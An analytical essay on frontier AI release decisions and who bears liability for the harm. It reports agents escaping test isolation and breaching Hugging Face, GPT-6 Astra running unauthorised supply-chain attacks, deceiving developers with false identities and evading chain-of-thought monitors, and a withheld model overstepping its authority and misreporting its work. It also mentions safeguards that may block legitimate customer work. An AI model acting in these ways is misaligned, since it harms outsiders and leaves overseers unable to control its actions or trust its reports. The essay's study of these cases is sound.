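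On 27 June, the on-call staff couldn't have known that the agents would attack another company two weeks later, but they did know that agents had found a way around the isolation that made the tests safe. Stopping would have been cheap. If a week's pause cost $1 million and a breach would do $100 million of damage, the pause was worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point.

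OpenAI has nearly conceded that it should have acted sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environments, which it might have noticed sooner if it had checked.

Nobody outside the company supervised the tests. Afterwards, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. They therefore did not examine the decision of 27 June or assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response were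 adequate.

The case for negligence is stronger here than for any of the other decisions. Staff had received repeated warnings, the precaution was available, and outsiders were harmed because it wasn't taken. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what the people who let the test continue understood about the risk to other companies. State attorneys general have begun asking for OpenAI's internal documents, which might show what those people understood.

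### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI knew of the danger when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and by 1 September the company had confirmed one. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A criminal with that ability could harm almost anyone who uses a computer, and the model might also attack someone without being asked.

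The company took substantial precautions. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitors that can stop a task. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, even on tasks unrelated to security.

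In tests with tricks for getting round its training, OpenAI says, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.915ⁿ,

which passes 50% at the eighth attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, and a successful trick still has to get past separate detection software before OpenAI suspends the account. The model's own refusals clearly can't protect the public by themselves.

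The evidence on whether Astra attacks without permission is mixed. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left nearby systems open as bait to see whether they would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. AISI got the opposite ranking before the launch, in tests where a model had to complete a security exercise but could also reach other people's software on a simulated internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

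AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations in which the model invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

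AISI had switched off the software that blocks cyberattacks, so the 29.2% figure doesn't show how often the public version would do this. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI's clean result doesn't rule out attempts, since a model that makes none in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments offered different temptations, but relying on either alone would be misleading.

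OpenAI knew about at least some of the unfavourable results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card described independent tests of this kind, but the launch announcement omitted them and presented Astra as far better behaved than Sol. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software security, but its criticism is fair, since most customers read the announcement and not the system card.

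The harder problem for OpenAI is that it relies on monitors that are becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replies that Astra did this mostly when instructed to, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the drop in flags is harder to interpret if Astra has become better at hiding misbehaviour.

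In December, AISI published further evidence that the Critical rating was justified. With the safeguards disabled, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra's typical run took about 43 hours and cost $429. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test also didn't measure the safeguards on the public version, and OpenAI didn't have the result when it decided to launch.

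A possibly safer way for OpenAI to get the benefits was to follow Anthropic's example and give the whole model to defenders for a few months before selling it to anyone else. OpenAI would have lost revenue, and its customers would have waited for help with science and programming unrelated to hacking. By restricting only the dangerous functions, OpenAI gave those customers most of what they wanted immediately. That is a good argument for its approach if the restrictions hold against determined attackers.

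OpenAI knowingly imposed a risk with the launch, but its precautions were too serious for this to look like indifference. On the public evidence, the launch was defensible but not proven to be justified. OpenAI said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A firmer verdict would require OpenAI's estimates of how likely those safeguards were to fail and how much damage would follow.

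### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it sometimes overstepped its authority and misreported its work. In a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. But CBS News reported that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks.

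Customers would have been the most immediate victims, since they might have trusted a false report of finished work or lost data to an action they hadn't approved. Outsiders were at risk as well, because a model that oversteps its permissions is more dangerous if it also hacks well. OpenAI waited as a precaution. It gave up little by doing so, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and the company planned to retrain the same underlying model. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards.

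OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the press accounts don't mention any outside body taking part in the decision. The company judged the model partly against its predecessor. It also referred to a "bar" for staying within scope, and outsiders would learn more if it published where that bar is.

OpenAI was right to withhold the model, based on the facts it has disclosed. The decision also shows that its safety staff can stop a launch, at least when a good substitute is already on the market. It doesn't show whether they could do so if a rival were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

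### Why withholding a model is ambiguous evidence

OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons long before Astra. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released the model in stages and published the largest version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was harmless by the standards of 2026, but nobody could be sure of that in advance, so the episode is consistent with both caution and marketing.

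A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is. The timing of an announcement can also benefit the company. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI spoke about GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives met President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show responsibility. But Mowshowitz reports that Altman described the delay on television as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company that only wanted publicity would probably have made more of it.

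Altman's description suggests ordinary quality control. Carmakers delay cars with faulty brakes, and nobody concludes that they are unusually concerned about strangers. To see how much we should learn from a withheld model, suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that a developer is careful or purely commercial. A careful developer would withhold a faulty model like GPT-6.1 Astra 90% of the time, and a commercial one 60% of the time, because faulty products annoy customers. After seeing the model withheld, the probability that the developer is careful is

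0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

which is only slightly higher than before.

Withholding a model that works well is better evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer would hold back a model like Mythos Preview half of the time, and a commercial developer would do so 10% of the time. The same calculation then gives an 83% chance that the developer is careful. But a commercial developer might also hold back a model because it lacks the computing power to serve many customers, as Richard Whaling suspected of Anthropic. If that raises its rate to 30%, the chance falls to about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an outsider should ask what a decision cost the company and whether it had another reason to make it.

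How a company uses a withheld model also matters. A developer may refuse to sell a model because it is too dangerous but still let its own staff use it every day.

### Models that stay inside the company

hugobowne, in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic began using an early version of that model internally on 24 February 2026. That was six weeks before the company told the public why it wouldn't sell it. Internal deployment does remove some of the danger. Criminals can't sign up for an account, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers.

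A withheld model may still do things nobody asked for, and a spy may steal its weights. Its developer may also use it to build a more capable one before anyone outside the company knows the first model exists. Outsiders have less chance to object, because developers usually publish a model's system card only at release.

The breach of Hugging Face shows that a model can harm people who have never heard of it. In the same month, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests, because a mistake had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. Even AISI, an official examiner, reported unauthorised actions by an agent during its own testing and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR has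 documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations into the worst of them.

Some incidents were minor. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea describes one from a report OpenAI published in July. Staff had told an internal model to share its results on Slack, the company's messaging system. Instead, it spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted a proposed change on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The incident seems to have done little harm, but the same behaviour could expose a company's secrets or damage someone else's software.

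The alignment tests and monitoring that OpenAI now requires for internal use are the right precautions if they work. But the company still controls them, and the results on Astra's hidden reasoning show that they may become less effective as models improve.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more capable than anything on sale and, in internal tests, difficult or even impossible to control.

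The sources gave two main reasons. The first is that training can reward cheating. In reinforcement learning, which developers use for part of training, a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it scores well, even if it cheated. This can strengthen the habit, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. The second is that cheating is becoming harder to catch. Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, but the sources said the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

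Staff at the two companies disagree about how to respond. Some think researchers can solve the control problem. Others think the companies should stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and some would stop training new ones altogether. Another option is to give outsiders access to only some of a model's capabilities, through products for particular fields such as science or mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

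OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and mentioned that it had recently delayed training a model while it improved security. Neither company denies the dispute in the replies Mills quotes.

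Anonymous sources can't tell us how common these views are. "Many employees" might mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The technical complaints are easier to believe because OpenAI has published similar findings about models gaming their rewards and evading monitors.

Keeping the strongest models inside the company can be bad for everyone else, even though it seems like a cautious compromise. The public remains exposed to a model that escapes or is stolen, while only a few companies can use it for research and business. A developer could partly meet Hansson's condition, that the people at risk must also benefit, by sharing what the model produces. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Other people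 can check and use a proof without access to the model, and the same is true of a software fix.

Stopping training is a simpler way to prevent a new model from escaping, but it also gives up whatever the model might have discovered. Its advocates need to say what evidence would persuade them to resume. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see danger even in internal testing and use. If they are right, a developer that waits until launch to ask whether a model is safe has already exposed other people to it for months.

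## Who pays now when a release causes harm?

When an AI model causes harm, the victim bears the loss first and keeps it unless the law, a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. For example, Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems after OpenAI's agents broke in, whether or not it later recovers the cost.

How much of their loss a victim can recover depends partly on their relationship with the developer. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually has to answer to its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed a refund policy, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Ordinary users' contracts with the developer typically limit what they can claim. No contract limits bystanders' claims, but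 they may not know that a model played any part in their injury.

Two lawsuits over the same deaths show the difference between users and bystanders. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death is a different question from whether it caused her son's.

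### What a claimant has to prove

American claimants have four main routes, and many try several at once. The details vary by state, so the table describes California, where most of these cases are.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Compensation |
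| Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused the injury | Compensation |
| Consumer-protection law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Orders and refunds, plus penalties if the state sues |
| Public nuisance | The conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that the whole public shares | Orders to stop the conduct and clean up |

In a negligence case, a claimant can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the claimants in four suits against OpenAI rely on a California statute against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. A violation is difficult to prove because the claimants have to attribute intent to a company whose software wrote the messages.

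Product liability for a defective design is strict, so a developer can be liable even if it was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The second test resembles the Hand formula, except that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Bystanders as well as customers can bring these claims.

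But product liability applies only to products. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", a description that would defeat these claims if the courts accepted it. The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her son's suicide. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. The judge let the claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case then settled, so no jury or appeal court tested that distinction.

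Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, and the constitutional right to free speech. Social media companies have recently done badly with both defences. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 order in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the harm came from the design of their platforms and not just from the content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 also fits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the developer's own model writes the answers.

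Consumer-protection and public nuisance claims don't require proof that a particular person was injured, so they suit states that want to prevent future harm. They do much less for victims. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, a private claimant can recover money the defendant took from them but not damages for an injury. A nuisance judgment can still be expensive for the defendant. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for removing old lead paint from homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was toxic. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

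### When recklessness raises the bill

Punitive damages are added to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the claimant must prove fraud, oppression or malice by clear and convincing evidence, so ordinary negligence isn't enough. Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. An engineer's unread warning would therefore help prove negligence but probably wouldn't support punitive damages.

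The Ford Pinto case shows what kind of evidence can support punitive damages. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when the Pinto he was riding in caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers had put off fixes that cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeal court upheld in 1981. If a system card reported a serious danger and executives then turned down a cheap safeguard, the card could serve as evidence in the same way as Ford's crash tests.

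The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a family won $5 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times that amount would add $45 million. Anthropic took in $45 million about every six hours in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's estimate of its revenue. One such award wouldn't deter a company that size, although hundreds might.

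### Raine and the other private suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about ending his life. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, his parents allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model he used. They say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. They allege that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, a figure they take from press reports, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. This last allegation is particularly important for punitive damages because Altman is an officer of the company.

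The parents still have to connect the brief testing to their son's death. GPT-4o had been in use for 11 months when he died, so OpenAI had plenty of time after the launch to find the fault. The type of test may also have mattered more than the time spent testing. The parents point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations. Another three months of single questions might have found nothing. But the haste would matter if more time would have led OpenAI to try long conversations.

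Their other main allegation, which doesn't depend on testing, is that five days before the launch OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going. In February 2025, they say, it also removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. TIME (2025) reported that, according to the family's lawyers, these claims changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. This theory is in some tension with the claim of rushed testing, since a company that chose a behaviour on purpose didn't need more tests to discover it. The automatic flags also don't prove that any executive knew about Adam.

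OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). It has also said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. These points could persuade a jury that OpenAI took reasonable care or wasn't the main cause of the harm. But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and millions of teenagers use ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

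A California court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases in February 2026. The order put them before one judge but did not address whether any of the claims were true. Families and users have kept filing since then:

- The parents of Sam Nelson, 19, who died of an accidental overdose, say that ChatGPT coached him to combine drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* reports that they want damages and a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions.
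- The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. As IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains, they argue that OpenAI gave the model a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text but a weaker one on medical advice.
- The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide, say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody alerted them. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want damages and limits on children's access until someone independent has verified that ChatGPT is safe.

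OpenAI called the Nelson and Wan cases heartbreaking and said that both people had used versions of ChatGPT that it has since withdrawn. The withdrawal is relevant to whether a court should order changes now, but it doesn't answer a claim for damages. Nelson's parents also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't affect other defences, so a claimant still has to prove causation.

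Bystanders' cases have an extra difficulty, because a person committed the crime. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman or failed to recognise the threat. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. The company argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The first argument is strong if ChatGPT only repeated facts that could be found in a library book, but weaker if a claimant can show that the chatbot adapted its advice to someone who had revealed a plan to kill.

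### What the states and campaigners want

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

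These cases concern what OpenAI told its customers, so the states have to show that its safety claims were misleading, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A developer that openly called its product dangerous would be harder to sue on this basis, even if the product did as much damage.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its controls, broke its internal policies and obstructed his investigation.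 He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It is fair to ask why California sued only one company, but if every laboratory knew that agents could escape, the danger was easier to foresee,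 which helps Bonta. OpenAI may have a better argument on nuisance, where a court weighs the harm against the conduct's social value. OpenAI can say its hacking tests help protect the public, though Bonta can reply that the tests would have been just as protective with a working monitor.

The broadest case is against five developers. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from November 2026, four non-profit groups including Public Citizen sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They allege that the developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that the technology threatens catastrophe. Much of their evidence is warnings from the developers' own executives. To sue under this law, a private group must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has held that staff time spent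 responding to an unfair practice can count, so the groups may meet that requirement. A judge may still hesitate to decide how five companies should develop AI.

Victims would receive little from most of these public cases.

| Lawsuit | Compensation for injuries or deaths | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Yes | Punitive damages, age checks, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits |
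| Eight states | Not usually available under consumer-protection law | Such laws generally provide orders and civil penalties, and sometimes refunds |
| Non-profit groups | No | Court orders |
| California | No | Court orders, return of customers' money, surrender of profits, and civil penalties |

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the two named OpenAI entities would owe

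80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In a 2022 case about pelvic implants, a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, or $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Either way, the money would go to public funds. Bonta objects that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments", but most of them wouldn't be reimbursed even if he won this case.

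### Contracts and insurance

Developers use contracts to move losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard US consumer terms provide the service "as is" and cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Most disputes must go to private arbitration. Business contracts have similar caps, and business customers often promise to cover claims arising from their own applications. In return, developers commonly offer to cover some copyright claims.

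Suppose a small firm pays $500 a month for a model, and an error in the model costs the firm $2 million. A liability cap equal to a year's fees would limit the firm's claim to $6,000, leaving it with 99.7% of the loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

These clauses don't bind bystanders. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and a company there can't use a contract to excuse its own fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence. Manufacturers generally can't disclaim strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer, which may be one reason OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Caps therefore limit liability for financial losses more effectively than for deaths.

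Insurers are becoming wary of covering harm that the developer won't pay for. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some types of policy. Some insurers sell specialist AI cover instead, so a business has to check its own policy. In California, insurance can't cover punitive damages, so a reckless developer would have to pay them itself.

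Insurers can price risks that arrive gradually and separately, such as car crashes, but one fault in a model that thousands of companies use could produce thousands of claims on the same day. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one source said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

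### Does certification protect a developer?

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill to let state-supervised private bodies certify AI developers' safety measures. His original version gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Supporters saw this as a reward for accepting outside checks. Critics feared that a developer could choose a lenient certifier and leave victims with nothing.

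Legislators amended the bill before it became law in September 2026, so certified developers may not have the defence it originally contained. Certification blocks a lawsuit only if the final statute expressly provides for this. Otherwise, it is evidence of care that a developer could use to answer a charge of negligence or recklessness, though a jury could still find that the developer had ignored a danger the certifier missed. Certification would be much less useful against a strict product-liability claim, which doesn't depend on how careful the developer was.

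### Europe's fines and Europe's compensation

The European Union's AI Act works mainly through fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines go to public budgets. Someone injured by a model can complain to a regulator but has to seek compensation elsewhere.

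The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is the most important law here, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

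These rules would help a family like the Raines, because the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. They wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face when an experimental model attacks its systems, because only individuals can claim and the product must have reached the market or entered service. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. In many member states, developers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer can't use this defence just because it didn't look for the defect.

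The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and withdrew it later that year. Businesses and other victims outside the product rules therefore depend on the ordinary law of each country.

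### Losses that no current rule reaches

Some victims go without compensation because they can't show that the release caused their harm. Suppose criminals carried out 100 serious cyberattacks a year before a model's release and 180 a year afterwards, and the release caused the whole increase. If nobody can tell which 80 attacks were extra, each victim can show only an 80 in 180 chance, or 44%, that the release caused the attack on them. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so all 180 victims could lose. A developer that hosts its model may have records linking the model to a particular attack, but it won't have such records if it publishes the weights.

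California eased this requirement in 1980 for people injured by a drug that many companies had made to the same formula, and let them recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. That solution fits AI poorly because models differ from one another and some attackers would have succeeded without any of them.

The law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses either. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for the trade they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they couldn't recover in negligence, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a payment network, thousands of shops could lose a day's sales and have to bear the loss themselves for the same reason. Judges limit these claims because one accident could otherwise produce an almost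 endless chain of them.

American law also rarely compensates people for a risk that never turned into harm. If a launch carries a 1% chance of disaster, 99 times out of 100 nobody has a claim. If the disaster does happen, human extinction would leave no one to bring a claim, and the victims of a smaller disaster could collect only what the developer and its insurers have, which may be a small fraction of the loss.

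## Who should pay when a release causes harm?

Suppose a criminal uses a new AI model to empty the pension accounts of a thousand people. The developer followed every standard precaution, the bank's fraud checks were weak, and the police never find the thief. If the law does nothing, the pensioners bear the whole loss. Four common principles would make someone else pay, but who pays depends on the principle.

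| Principle | Who pays for the stolen pensions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The one at fault pays | The thief, and the bank if its checks were careless | People should answer for what they do wrong |
| The one who can prevent the harm most cheaply pays | The bank or the developer | There will be fewer thefts in future |
| The one who profits pays | The developer, and perhaps the bank | Whoever takes the gains should take the losses |
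| Everyone who benefits shares the loss | All the developer's customers, through prices or a levy | Many small costs are easier to bear than a few ruined lives |

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of charging whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, regardless of blame. If a bank could have stopped a theft for $100,000 and the AI developer only for $10 million, the bank should pay, because a bank that expects to pay will spend the $100,000. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research finding that the developer can usually prevent AI accidents most cheaply. Users can do less to avoid harm as models act more independently, and developers know more about the models' faults.

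The principle that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm also supports charging developers, though less clearly when a developer gives its model's weights away. Sharing the loss helps compensate victims, but if every customer pays the same charge whatever happens, nobody has a new reason to be careful.

One argument for charging even a careful developer is fairness. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for harm when they impose much more danger on others than others impose on them. The pensioners posed no danger to the developer, unlike drivers, who endanger one another about equally. Hansson's condition that the people at risk must also benefit has a similar basis.

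### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. In theory, both rules lead a solvent, well-informed developer to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but they can lead it to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the developer and its customers but would cause strangers $3 billion of expected harm even after every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would go ahead under negligence because it would owe nothing for that harm, but would hold back under strict liability because it would expect to owe the full $3 billion.

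In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests but not its decision to release a model that nobody fully understands.

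Courts also tend to judge a company's care by comparison with the rest of its industry, despite Hand's tugboat ruling. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that a single insurer covering a whole industry might therefore prefer to keep standards low, because higher ones would expose more of its customers to lawsuits. Strict liability removes this reason to keep standards low.

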